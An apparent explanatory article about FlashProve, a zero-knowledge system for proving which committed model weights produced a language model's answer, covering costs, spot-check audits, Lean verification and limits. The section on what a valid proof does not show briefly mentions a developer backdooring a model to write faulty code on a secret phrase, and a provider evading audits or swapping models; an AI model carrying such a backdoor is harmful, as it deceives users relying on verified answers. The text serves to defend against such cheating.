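Batching lets the chip carry out parts of several proofs at the same time, so less of it sits idle. All the requests in a batch also use the same weights, so one set of openings in the encoded table can be used to check the weight commitment for the whole batch. Together with the shared weight transfers, these savings brought the average time per proof down from about 58 seconds to about 9.

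The hash that determines which positions to open has to cover the whole batch. Otherwise the prover could adjust a false claim about the firm's contract to fit those positions.

Sharing also makes a commitment last longer, because the commitment is limited by the number of batches rather than the number of requests. With 24 requests per batch, a commitment covers 24 times as many requests as it would if the provider proved them one at a time.

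Each customer still gets a separate proof. The firm doesn't need the other customers' prompts or replies to check its own.

### From the trace to the verdict

When the firm's request comes up, the prover has a trace that starts with the contract and ends with "Yes". It commits to tables of the traced values by hashing them, adding random numbers so that the hashes and later openings reveal nothing. It then uses the hashes to derive the random numbers that a live verifier would have sent. It uses these numbers to combine the many claims about products, remainders and functions into sums, and runs sumcheck on the sums. Finally, it opens the positions that connect the results to its tables and to the weight commitment. The finished proof is one file of about 19 megabytes.

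The firm gives its verifier the file, the commitment it downloaded earlier, the tokens of the contract and question, and the token "Yes". The verifier then does the following:

1. It hashes the prover's messages to recompute the random numbers.
2. It follows each sumcheck run and tests whether the prover's polynomials add up.
3. It computes for itself the values that depend on the public text and the checked token.
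4. It checks the opened positions against the hashes, including the commitment to M's weights.

If everything agrees, the verifier accepts. Except for a negligible chance of a successful forgery, the firm then knows that the weights behind the commitment give "Yes" the top score after its question. The verifier's check takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Suppose instead that an intruder changed M's "Yes" to "No" before it reached the firm. The provider still has "Yes" on record, so it makes a valid proof for "Yes", and the firm's verifier rejects that proof when the firm enters "No". The verifier would also reject the proof if the firm had deleted a comma from its copy of the contract. A rejection shows that the proof, the text and the commitment don't match, and the firm has to find out which one is wrong.

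### Whole-number arithmetic and 4-bit weights

FlashProve proves answers from a version of Maverick that uses only whole numbers. The team made this version from a third party's 4-bit copy. Its small weights save memory. With 16-bit weights, the prover would need a much larger host computer and would have to transfer three to four times as much data.

Each group of weights in a 4-bit copy has a fractional scaling factor, so the model does not yet use only whole numbers. A common solution is to replace the factor with a nearby fraction whose denominator is a power of two. For example, if a layer's sum is 5,250 and the factor is 0.0137, the exact result is 71.9. Multiplying by 14 and dividing by 1,024 gives 71.8, and both round to 72. Some results round differently, and the differences can build up over 48 layers until another token has the top score.

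The commitment therefore binds the provider to the converted weights, but the provider's ordinary servers may run a floating-point version of the same model. For example, the team used an 8-bit floating-point copy in the comparison with vLLM. If the floating-point version answered "Yes" and the whole-number version preferred "No", an honest provider could not make a proof for "Yes".

### Greedy decoding

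The statement about the highest score applies only when the model always chooses the highest-scoring token. When a chatbot picks at random instead, more than one token is legitimate. Proving that the model could have continued "The capital of France is" with "located" would be weak evidence that it did, because it could also have chosen thousands of other words.

A stronger proof would have to show that the provider picked the token using a random number it had not chosen to get that token. The provider could, for example, commit to a secret seed in advance and derive each random number from the seed and the prompt. The prover would then have to prove the exact probabilities and the random draw as well as the scores, whereas greedy decoding requires only comparisons between the scores.

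### The window of 1,024 tokens

The prompt and the checked part of the reply must fit within 1,024 tokens combined. 孙 gives no reason for the limit, but proving a long text takes much more computation because the number of attention comparisons grows with the square of the length. A text of 100,000 tokens is about 98 times as long as a full FlashProve window but needs about 9,500 times as many comparisons in each attention head. At that length, the billion attention scores of one request would become nearly ten trillion if every layer compared every pair of tokens.

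Ordinary serving software does these comparisons quickly and discards the intermediate results. A prover can't discard them because it has to prove that the comparisons were done correctly, including the rounding and softmax steps. Frontier models accept hundreds of thousands or even millions of tokens, but FlashProve in its present form could not handle most long contracts or a long conversation about one.

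### Checking every token of a reply

In a further test, FlashProve checked every token of the reply instead of one, and 孙 reports no measurable difference in proving time. The team measured a speed of about 39 checked reply tokens a second, or 110 tokens a second counting everything in the window. If the batches were the same size as in the main test, each window held about 364 reply tokens and 660 prompt tokens.

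The prover could check so many more tokens with almost no extra computation because it was already processing the entire text. It has to repeat only the last step at each checked position, which turns the model's final intermediate values into scores for the whole vocabulary. That step uses about a billion parameters, while the rest of the model uses about 15 billion for every token in the window. Even if the main test ran the last step only once, running it 364 times would add only about 2% to the number of multiplications.

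A rule that demanded the top score at every position would reject many long, honest replies. In Solberg's figures, the whole-number model disagrees with the 16-bit model at 6.8% or more of positions in Wikipedia text. If the rate were the same for replies, and each position were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies from the 16-bit model would agree with the whole-number model at every position. A model's own replies are probably more predictable than Wikipedia, so the real rate of agreement should be higher, but many honest replies would still fail.

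This may be why the optional setting for stored replies uses a looser standard, as Solberg reports. For "Yes, in clause 7", the firm can therefore get either a strict proof that "Yes" scored highest or a looser check that also covers the clause number.

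## What the proofs cost

Anthropic measured FlashProve on a single H100 graphics processor (GPU) and 24 CPU cores, using the 4-bit integer version of Llama 4 Maverick and a window of 1,024 tokens per request. The prover also needs about 290 gigabytes of host memory, though Solberg puts the figure at about 260.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving one request on its own | about 58 seconds |
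| Proving 24 requests together | about 223 seconds (9.3 seconds each) |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB |
| Checking one proof on 24 CPU threads | about 17 seconds |
| Checking one proof on one CPU thread | about 21 seconds |
| Preparing a commitment | about 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
| One-time download for the verifier | about 6.5 MB |

孙 takes the proving times from the technical report, and Pogorelec gives the proof size and checking times. The repository's performance guide, which Razzaq summarises, has nearly the same figures. It lists 221 to 226 seconds for a batch of 24 and the same 6.5 megabytes for the one-time download.

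Batching makes the prover about six times faster, but batches of more than 24 requests add little speed. The guide's speed for batches of 64 works out to 8.3 seconds per request, only a second less than for batches of 24.

Extra CPU threads barely speed up the check, probably because most of the verifier's steps have to run one after another. An auditor with many proofs would do better to give each thread its own proof. If there is enough memory, 24 threads could then check 24 proofs in about 21 seconds, instead of checking one proof in 17 seconds.

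The 39 minutes of preparation hardly matter, because one H100 would need almost five years to use up a commitment. A provider with a thousand H100s would use up a commitment in under two days, but could prepare the next one on a single chip in the meantime.

The proofs' size is a bigger burden. An exchange of 1,024 tokens is about 4 kilobytes of English text, and its proof is more than 4,000 times as large. Proofs for a million requests would fill about 19 terabytes.

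### Tokens per second

The headline speed counts every token in every window:

24 × 1,024 ÷ 223 ≈ 110 tokens a second

Many of these tokens belong to the prompt, which the user already has. In the test that checked whole replies, each window held about 364 reply tokens, so the rate for reply tokens alone was 24 × 364 ÷ 223, or about 39 a second. In the main test, each proof checked a single token, so the rate was one token every 9.3 seconds.

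### Overhead compared with ordinary inference

Anthropic's range of 70 to 95 times comes from two comparisons with vLLM, which ran an 8-bit floating-point copy of Maverick on eight H100s. For the same 24 requests, FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM's prefill. That implies vLLM took about 3.1 GPU-seconds, or 0.4 seconds on all eight GPUs. At the heaviest load tested, the ratio rose to about 94, presumably because vLLM uses its GPUs more efficiently when it has more text to process. Song gives 71 to 93 times, which is what the slightly faster run in the performance guide would produce.

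The comparison leaves out generating the reply, which takes much more GPU time per token than prefill, so the overhead relative to the total GPU time for serving a request is lower than 72 times. The ratio depends on the length of the reply and how many users share the server. If serving a request took four times as much GPU time as the prefill Anthropic measured, the ratio would be 18.

Such ratios depend strongly on the choice of baseline, as Solberg's measurements of Sable show. Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token sequence in which Qwen2.5-32B had generated the last 16 tokens. Solberg timed the same work in Sable's own whole-number engine and in SGLang, a widely used serving program, at 8-bit precision.

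| Baseline for the same proof | Time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Sable's engine, prefill and 16 new tokens | 1.86 s | 50 times |
| Sable's engine, prefill only | 1.30 s | 71 times |
| SGLang, prefill and 16 new tokens | about 1.1 s | about 90 times |
| SGLang, prefill only | 0.46 s | about 200 times |

In the last row, which most resembles Anthropic's comparison, Sable's overhead is nearly three times FlashProve's, although Sable's headline overhead of 41 to 50 times looks better. A slow baseline can also make a prover's overhead look smaller. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Solberg's overhead is only 17 times, largely because Sable's engine takes a fifth of a second to write each token. Against prefill alone, the overhead is 41 times.

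Anthropic's ratio also applies only to short texts. In Solberg's tests, one sequence of 16,384 tokens took 1.57 times as long to prove as four sequences of 4,096, because the longer sequence needs more attention comparisons. Ordinary inference also slows down with length, so the ratio may rise or fall for longer texts.

Besides GPU time, the provider has to pay for the host machine, for storing the exact text of each exchange until the prover gets to it, and for sending out the proofs. All of this is in addition to the cost of the original inference.

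Some of the overhead comes from the hardware. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that AI chips have special circuits for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs need finite-field numbers of 31 to 256 bits. FlashProve uses 64-bit finite-field numbers. Until very recently, provers didn't use the special circuits and did almost all their work on a GPU's ordinary integer circuits.

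Justifying the intermediate results adds more work. Sable's 4,096-token proof needs 108 billion table lookups, or about 26 million per token. Xia and colleagues measured six provers and found that the slowest operation varied with the proof system and the input length, so speeding up any one operation would not help all six equally.

### The price of a proof

The cost of a proof depends on what the provider pays for its chips. Solberg cites a public price of $2.50 an hour for an RTX PRO 6000, the Nvidia GPU on which Sable runs. If an H100 rented for the same amount, a proof in a batch of 24 would cost:

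9.3 seconds × $2.50 ÷ 3,600 ≈ $0.0065, or about two thirds of a cent

At $4 an hour, it would cost about one cent. A request that the provider proved on its own would cost about 4 cents at the lower price. The law firm could easily afford that when a lot of money depends on the answer.

If the booking assistant sent a million requests a day, each filling the window, proving all of them would cost about $6,500 a day and keep 108 H100s running around the clock. The prefill for those requests would cost about $90 a day at the same rental price.

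### Spot checks

A customer who wants to know whether a provider is substituting models doesn't need a proof of every answer. Suppose the provider substitutes a share *f* of its answers, and the customer asks for proofs of *k* answers chosen at random. Each chosen answer has a chance of 1 − *f* of being genuine, and the provider escapes only if all of them are. The chance of catching at least one substitution is therefore:

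1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If one answer in ten is a substitute, 44 proofs give a 99% chance of catching at least one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%. The table uses the batch speed and the price of $2.50 an hour.

| Share substituted | Proofs for a 95% chance | Proofs for a 99% chance | GPU time for 99% | Cost for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 1 minute | $0.05 |
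| 20% | 14 | 21 | 3 minutes | $0.14 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 7 minutes | $0.28 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 71 minutes | $2.96 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 12 hours | $29.70 |

These numbers are the same whether the customer sent ten thousand requests or ten million. For a customer with a million requests, 459 proofs would add about 3% to the GPU time for prefill. By contrast, two of the answer-based tests described earlier never detected 10% substitution with 200 requests.

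The formula holds only if the answers are fixed before anyone chooses which ones to check. A provider that knew in advance which answers would be checked could run the real model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. A customer can meet this condition by saving every answer and choosing which ones to check later.

The provider must not control which outputs are sampled either. Song assumes that a dishonest provider will abandon unfavourable proofs and try again. If the provider derived the sample by hashing its own records, it could keep making small changes to them until the sample contained no substituted outputs. With 44 proofs and 10% of outputs substituted, this would take about a hundred attempts.

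Song's FlashProve-Next has this problem within a single answer, because it checks only random parts of the computation. Seven random samples would give a 99% chance of catching an answer for which half the computation was bad. FlashProve-Next takes 105 samples from each of three groups, so even a provider making 2⁶⁴ attempts would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting such an answer accepted.

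A provider that can refuse requests for proofs could escape detection by claiming to have lost the records of exactly those answers that came from the cheaper model. The customer therefore has to count a missing proof as a failed one, or at least agree with the provider in advance on how many proofs may be missing.

By default, FlashProve checks only the first token of the reply. Two models often start an answer with the same word, and the provider could then make a valid proof for the substitute's answer. If the provider substituted 10% of answers, and the substitute's first token matched the real model's top choice 60% of the time, only 4% of all answers would fail the check. The customer would then need 113 proofs instead of 44.

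An honest provider can also fail if it serves the 16-bit model, because FlashProve's whole-number model sometimes produces a different token. If the first tokens of replies differed at the 6.8% rate found in Wikipedia text, about three of the 44 proofs would fail, and the provider would have less than a 5% chance of passing an audit that requires every proof to succeed. To avoid this, the provider would have to serve the whole-number model, or the customer would have to allow some failures and ask for more proofs to compensate.

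### Comparison with other proof systems

Several groups have built provers for language models since 2024. zkLLM was an early system for models with billions of weights. DeepProve covers whole replies from small models. VerInf, an open-source system, was run on Maverick before FlashProve's release, and the company Attestable announced its own prover on 11 August 2026, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports. Xia and colleagues list the published costs of several such systems but warn against comparing them directly, because the hardware, security levels, precision and text lengths differ.

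| System | Model | Hardware | Proving | Proof size | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Under 0.2 MB | – |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | Up to 86 tokens a minute | – | 1 to 3.7 s |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | One DGX Spark | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | 93.6 GB | 17.7 hours |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 | 53 to 77 tokens a second | 4.6 to 8.3 MB | 0.16 to 0.65 s |
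| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 | 223 s for 24 × 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB | 17 to 21 s |

Solberg compares the proving times by dividing them by the number of tokens and the number of parameters each token uses. zkLLM needed 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token, and FlashProve needs 0.56, about 54 times less. Part of that gain comes from FlashProve's newer hardware, the H100, which is one generation after zkLLM's A100. Both systems hide the weights. zkLLM's proofs are about a hundred times smaller than FlashProve's, but they rely on elliptic curves and so are not secure against quantum computers.

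Sable needs 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds on Qwen2.5-32B, about the same as FlashProve, although Sable doesn't hide the weights. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it needs 6 to 11 times as long as FlashProve. Solberg attributes the gap partly to attention and to committing all of the model's weights, neither of which gets faster when a token uses fewer experts. FlashProve also benefits from its short window, in which attention is a small part of the work.

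Published estimates can make older systems look slower than they were. *DiFR* (2025), which is about a way to check inference with less computation, repeats an estimate that zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply, plus 23 days for commitments. The estimate multiplies the times for one pass and one commitment by 2,000, but a single pass covers 2,048 tokens and a provider commits to a model only once. If the prompt and finished reply together fit within 2,048 tokens, zkLLM could prove the reply in one pass of about 13 minutes.

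VerInf ran on the same model as FlashProve, so the press used it to show how much faster FlashProve is. 杨 reports that performance improved 5,500-fold and checking up to 5,000-fold. The 5,500 figure matches VerInf's 14.3 hours divided by FlashProve's 9.3 seconds. The 5,000 figure matches the ratio of the proof sizes, not the checking times.

The comparison of proving times is unfair to VerInf. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, which vLLM (2026) describes as a desk-side machine. According to noze's *Local inference on DGX Spark* (2026), the machine has 128 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 273 gigabytes a second, roughly a tenth of an H100's speed. Maverick's weights in FlashProve's form would not fit in that memory. FlashProve's 9.3 seconds is also an average over a batch. For one request at a time, the ratio falls from about 5,500 to 890, and part of that gap is due to FlashProve's faster chip.

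The proof sizes are a better basis for comparison because they don't depend on the machine. The checking times are also a better basis, since VerInf's verifier used 20 CPU cores and FlashProve's used 24 threads. FlashProve's check was about 3,700 times faster. But 孙 notes that the two tests proved different tasks, so these ratios don't measure the proof systems alone.

DeepProve's 86 tokens a minute is far below FlashProve's 110 a second, even though DeepProve's model is about 60 times smaller than the part of Maverick that a token uses. But DeepProve ran on CPUs and proved every token of the replies, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is better.

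Attestable's test used the same kind of chip as FlashProve's. If Gemma 4 uses all 31 billion parameters for every token, Attestable's system takes about 0.4 to 0.6 picoseconds per parameter per token, which is similar to FlashProve. Its proofs are less than half the size of FlashProve's and take under a second to check, even though they cover texts of up to 16,000 tokens. On these figures, Attestable's system would be more practical for customers.

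Attestable's figures are much harder to check than FlashProve's, however. Anyone with an H100 and enough host memory can run FlashProve's published code and measure its speed, but noze found no public code for repeating Attestable's tests as of 12 August. The company called its figures "alpha results" and did not name the proof system or publish a soundness analysis. Attestable also claims 100 bits of security, while FlashProve aims for 128, and a lower target generally allows smaller proofs.

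## What has been checked by machine and what has not

Unlike most software faults, one that lets false proofs pass can stay hidden for years, because honest proofs still pass and nothing stops working. Suppose a verifier should compare 64 positions in an encoded table, but a wrong constant makes it compare only ten. A forger's chance of success could rise from below 2⁻¹²⁸ to about one in a million per attempt. An ordinary laptop could then forge a proof in about a second, and the law firm would see the same "accepted" as for an honest proof.

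Other users of these proofs face the same danger. Lean's *ArkLib*, which describes a project to formally verify such systems, notes that Ethereum plans to have its computers check a short proof of each block instead of re-running every transaction. A fault in the verifier could let a thief get fake transactions accepted.

孙 reports that Claude helped optimise FlashProve's zkSNARK techniques, which is another reason for careful checking. Optimising a proof system often means removing steps that look unnecessary, but one of those steps may be what prevents a forgery. A human reviewer may also struggle to reconstruct why a model made a particular choice.

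### What a Lean proof guarantees

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from Lean's basic rules and rejects any step that doesn't, whether Claude or a human wrote it, so nobody has to read the proof to trust it. The three theorems about FlashProve's protocol, on completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge, therefore give much stronger evidence than tests could. The soundness theorem, for example, covers every forger its definitions allow, including ones nobody has thought to test.

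The theorems still rest on assumptions. Security proofs for hash-based systems usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, the idealised function described earlier, and Lean can't establish that a real function such as BLAKE2 behaves like one. Pogorelec doesn't list FlashProve's assumptions, so readers have to find them in the Lean statements. Checking them matters because a theorem with an impossible assumption, such as "if 1 = 2, no forger can succeed", has a valid proof but is worthless as evidence of security.

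The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one people intended. The guide puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, along with code meant to trick the user, and recommends checking anything in that category with comparator, a stricter checking tool.

Even strict tools can't catch a misleading definition. For *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny Lean files that all compiled. One contained no trick, five appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one presented 1 as a prime number. Listing the axioms exposed two of the tricks, and rechecking the finished proof exposed a third. The other three passed every automated check, including one by a separate kernel, and only a person reading the definitions could catch them.

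*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) did the same with Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The paper replaced the exact equality with a subtraction that stops at zero, so that 6 − 20 gives 0 instead of −14. With that change, the primes 3 and 3 "add up" to 20, and to every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels correctly accepted the altered statement, which is true but is not Goldbach's conjecture.

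### Applying the Xena tests

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, lists questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code, starting with whether the Lean statement matches the claim made in ordinary language. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 prompted the post. About 290 of the papers came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results.

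A reader would have to check that FlashProve's Lean protocol follows the model's real architecture and rounding rules, and that the soundness theorem covers the one-message proofs that customers receive, not just a live exchange. Anthropic supplies the interactive visualiser to help with this. No one outside Anthropic appears to have published the results of a full comparison.

The proofs' success is some evidence that the statements are right. Xena makes this argument about the company Axiom's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. A wrong definition there would probably have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable. The argument is weaker for a security theorem, because many mistakes make such a theorem easier to prove. For example, the soundness proof would still succeed if the definitions left out one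 of a forger's options.

Xena's next check is whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claims about the work until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code did compile. Anyone can download FlashProve's Lean code and try to compile it, preferably in a sandbox that keeps unfamiliar code away from other files. They could then list the axioms and run comparator, as the Lean guide advises.

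Xena mentions that Lean's kernel has had a soundness bug, so it could accept a proof of something false. Checking proofs with a second kernel written by other people reduces that risk. For FlashProve, a mistaken definition seems more likely than a kernel bug, and a second kernel wouldn't find it.

### The two verifiers

The team wrote the slow verifier in Lean, so they could also prove a theorem about the program itself. According to Pogorelec, they proved that this verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. If the programmer had left out a check, that proof should have failed, unless the protocol's definition left out the same check. The guarantee still depends on Lean's compiler translating the program correctly into processor instructions.

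The evidence for the C++ verifier, which is meant for everyday use, is that it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof. This rules out many ordinary mistakes. For example, if the two programs hashed the same data in different orders, they would derive different random numbers, and the C++ verifier would reject honest proofs.

But a proof file contains about 150 million bits, and no test could cover more than a tiny part of the possible files. Pogorelec doesn't report how many proofs the team tried. If the team chose 1,000 at random from some collection and the verifiers agreed on all of them, that would show, with 95% confidence, that the verifiers disagree on fewer than 0.3% of the proofs in that collection. It would show almost nothing about a file an attacker had designed to make them disagree.

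The rounding check described earlier requires the prover to show that a remainder is between 0 and 15. If the C++ verifier left out this range check, both programs would still accept every honest proof, because honest remainders are always in range. Randomly damaging valid proofs probably wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because most of the damaged files would fail some other check first, such as a hash comparison. To expose it, a tester would have to build a proof with an out-of-range remainder, such as 23, and make everything else in the proof consistent with it.

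A customer could reduce the risk by using the C++ verifier for routine checks and the slower Lean verifier when a lot depends on the answer. If the law firm took its dispute to court, the judge could ask for the Lean check.

### From the paper to the running code

According to Pogorelec, Anthropic concedes that the paper, the Lean protocol and the code that runs may not match. The evidence for a match differs depending on which two are compared.

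| Link | Evidence that the two match |
|---|---|
| Paper and Lean protocol | People have to compare them by reading |
| Lean protocol and Lean verifier | A proof in Lean |
| Lean verifier and C++ verifier | The same verdict on every test proof |
| Lean protocol and prover | Ordinary testing and code review |

Other teams have tried to connect their Lean proofs directly to running code. Nethermind's *Proof-of-Concept Formal Verification of SP1 zk chips* (2025) covers SP1, Succinct's proof system, whose software parts are called "chips". Nethermind's engineers extracted the equations that the software enforces, translated them into Lean, and proved that they matched a specification of what each chip should do. Because the equations come from the software itself, the proof is less likely to differ from the program.

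Formal verification protects only the parts it covers. In October 2025, Succinct and Nethermind announced a joint effort to verify all the core chips of a newer version, SP1 Hypercube. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, explains that the work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system, but SP1 Hypercube still had a bug, as the title indicates. A customer who hears that a proof system is "formally verified" should ask which parts were verified.

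Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published less than two weeks before FlashProve, describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Similar proofs could show that a specially designed file can't crash the C++ verifier or take control of the computer, but they wouldn't show that the verifier performs every check in the protocol. To show that, Anthropic would need to prove that the C++ and Lean verifiers always give the same verdict.

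### What a faulty prover could do

No formal tools check the prover, according to Pogorelec. This doesn't threaten soundness, because the soundness theorem already assumes that the prover may be dishonest. A dishonest provider can rewrite its prover however it likes, so an accidental fault gives it no new power, and the firm only has to trust its verifier.

The provider, however, has to trust the prover. A faulty prover might produce a proof that the verifier rejects even though the answer is correct, and the firm might then accuse an honest provider of cheating. The provider can guard against this by checking each proof before sending it.

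Leaks of the weights are more serious, because a leaky proof can pass every check. In the masking example from earlier, the prover hid the polynomial 2x² + 12x + 18, which would give away the weights, by multiplying it by 4 and adding the mask 5x² + x − 3. Suppose a customer sends the same request again and a fault in the random number generator produces the same mask, while the verifier's random multiplier is now 7. The customer receives:

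- first proof: 13x² + 49x + 69
- second proof: 19x² + 85x + 123

Both proofs pass because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 4 × 50 in the first and 7 × 50 in the second. But subtracting the first polynomial from the second removes the mask and leaves 6x² + 36x + 54. Dividing by 3, the difference between the multipliers, gives the secret polynomial.

The zero-knowledge theorem assumes that the prover chooses a new random mask each time, but the theorem doesn't show that the program running on the GPU does so. Companies with closed weights, which have the most to lose from a leak, would therefore rely on the part of FlashProve with the least formal checking. An auditor for such a company should probably start with the code that generates and uses random numbers.

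### Succinct's experience with VEIL

Rahul Dalal's work on VEIL, Succinct's method for adding zero-knowledge, shows in more detail how Claude can help with such proofs. VEIL depended on about 30 pages of new arguments that no outside expert had reviewed. Dalal used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to write definitions, theorem statements and proofs in Lean. This took people one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas formalising a proof by hand often takes ten times as long.

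Lean exposed an error in the paper. One protocol was supposed to have perfect zero-knowledge, in which a simulator's imitations have exactly the same probabilities as real proofs. It had only statistical zero-knowledge, which allows a negligible difference. Dalal writes that this doesn't matter in practice, but reviewers could easily have missed it.

Claude wrote most of the proofs without help, and Dalal never caught it taking shortcuts that would compromise them. It had much more trouble with the definitions. It couldn't find a good way to define an interactive protocol, so people designed that part. It also confused "for every A there is a B" with "there is one B that works for every A".

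A more dangerous mistake was to define dishonest provers too weakly, without information that a real attacker would have by that round. In the two-step sumcheck example, the verifier picked x = 2 after the first step, and a real forger would use that number to choose its second polynomial. If the definition withheld the number from the forger, Lean could accept a soundness theorem that didn't cover real attacks.

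People had to find such mistakes by reading, and for a full cryptographic protocol that can mean auditing a thousand lines of Lean. The team found most of the problems only after building a tool that displayed the Lean code next to the English statements. Dalal now recommends writing the definitions and theorem statements by hand and using the model only for the proofs, and doesn't consider the result a substitute for peer review.

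FlashProve's visualiser has a similar purpose, and Dalal worked on both projects. But there is no evidence that FlashProve uses VEIL, and Pogorelec's description of the repository doesn't mention it. The mistakes in VEIL's definitions show what a reviewer should look for in FlashProve, but they aren't evidence that FlashProve contains the same mistakes.

### Outside audits

As of early December 2026, there were no known outside security audits of FlashProve and no known reports of forged proofs or leaked weights. The researchers at EPFL and MIT helped build the system, so their involvement doesn't count as an independent review. Solberg's comparison with Sable is mostly about performance and is not a security audit.

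The lack of reported flaws is only weak evidence of safety. The code had been public for just a month, and no company was known to rely on it, so attackers had little to gain from breaking it.

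## What a valid proof does not show

If FlashProve's cryptography and code have no faults and the law firm's verifier accepts the proof for "Yes", the firm knows that one particular set of weights gives "Yes" the top score after one exact piece of text. The firm could still be wrong about the contract, which model those weights belong to, and what else shaped the answer.

### A proven answer can be false

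A proof is just as valid for a wrong answer as for a correct one. For example, M may have wrongly answered "Yes" by treating a clause headed "Termination" as a right to end the contract early, when the clause only covers who returns the equipment when the contract ends. Asking again won't help, because greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same text.

Knowing which model produced the answer still helps the firm judge how far to trust it. If an evaluator had found that M answers 96% of such questions correctly and a cheaper model 80%, the firm would know from a valid proof that the 96% figure applies. Someone would still have to read the clause to check whether this answer is one of the 4% that M gets wrong.

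A valid proof does not show that the weights are safe. A developer could train a model to favour the developer's products, or to write faulty code whenever a secret phrase appears, and then commit to those weights. Every biased or faulty answer would still come with a valid proof.

This distinction matters for one use that Anthropic has suggested. As 孙 describes it, a company about to release a software patch could prove that a given model had spent at least a million tokens looking for a vulnerability in it and found none. At FlashProve's current limit, that would take at least 977 requests, each covering a page or two of code and discussion. The proofs would show that the search took place, but the patch could still contain a vulnerability that the model missed. The company could also use weak prompts, or run several searches and publish only one that found nothing. Cheating would be harder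 if someone else chose the prompts and the number of attempts beforehand.

### Linking a commitment to a model's name

As Constantin notes, the provider itself publishes the commitment. The commitment is a string of characters with no model name in it, so the customer has only the provider's word that it belongs to M. Suppose the provider retrained M after an evaluator had tested it, and the new version refused fewer dangerous requests. The provider could publish a commitment to the new version under the old name, and every proof would pass. A switch to a much smaller model would be easier to catch, because FlashProve doesn't hide the architecture, but only if the customer knows M's architecture.

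A provider could also show different customers different commitments under the same name. A public log to which the provider can only add entries would expose this. Web browsers already rely on such logs to catch false website certificates.

For open models, outsiders could check that a commitment belongs to the named model. For Maverick, they would have to repeat both conversions of Meta's weights, to 4 bits and then to whole numbers, and recompute the commitment. The host would also have to reveal the random numbers that FlashProve mixes into the commitment, but it would lose little by doing so because the weights are already public.

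Outsiders can't do this for a closed model, but an evaluator could vouch for the link by checking proofs during its tests and publishing the commitment in its report. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version that doesn't require trusting the evaluator. The developer proves the model's outputs on a whole test set and packages the proofs into a certificate of the model's score. A customer could then check that the certificate and the proof for a new answer refer to the same commitment. At FlashProve's batch speed, proving one token for each of 1,000 short test questions would take one H100 about 2.6 hours and cost about $6.50 at the rental price used earlier.

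A regulator that wanted to allow only approved models could keep a list of those models' commitments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that states might need to verify that powerful models are widely deployed only after someone has evaluated their risks. In that case, the states would also have to agree on who may add a model to the list.

OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, describes a similar list in a system for assembling blocks of transactions. One program in the system keeps the list of permitted software versions. Each entry is computed from hashes of an application's code, data and configuration. Any user can have a proof verified, but changing the list requires special permission. A registry of models could work the same way, and its users would have to trust whoever held that permission.

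Such a list would also need regular updates, because a provider has to replace each FlashProve commitment after a limited number of batches, even if the weights stay the same. Because the commitments hide the weights, an outsider can't tell whether the old and new ones contain the same model, so a provider could switch models at each renewal. In principle, the provider could rule this out with a further zero-knowledge proof that both commitments contain the same weights.

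### The version proved and the version served

The mismatch between a floating-point model on the provider's servers and the whole-number model in the proof is one of the limitations that 孙 lists. The two are most likely to disagree when the top two tokens have almost equal scores. Suppose the scores for the firm's question are:

| Version of M | "Yes" | "No" | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point, which answered the firm | 21.40 | 21.37 | "Yes" |
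| Whole-number, behind the commitment | 21.35 | 21.38 | "No" |

The rounding moved each score by at most 0.05, but that is enough to reverse the order. The provider answered honestly but can't prove it. If "Yes" had led by 6 points, the same rounding would not have changed the order.

One remedy is to accept any token whose score is within, say, 0.1 of the highest. The honest provider could then prove "Yes", but a dishonest one could prove "No" from the same commitment, since both scores are within the margin. A tolerance therefore weakens the proof most when the top scores are close, which is when a customer might most want to know which answer the model scored highest.

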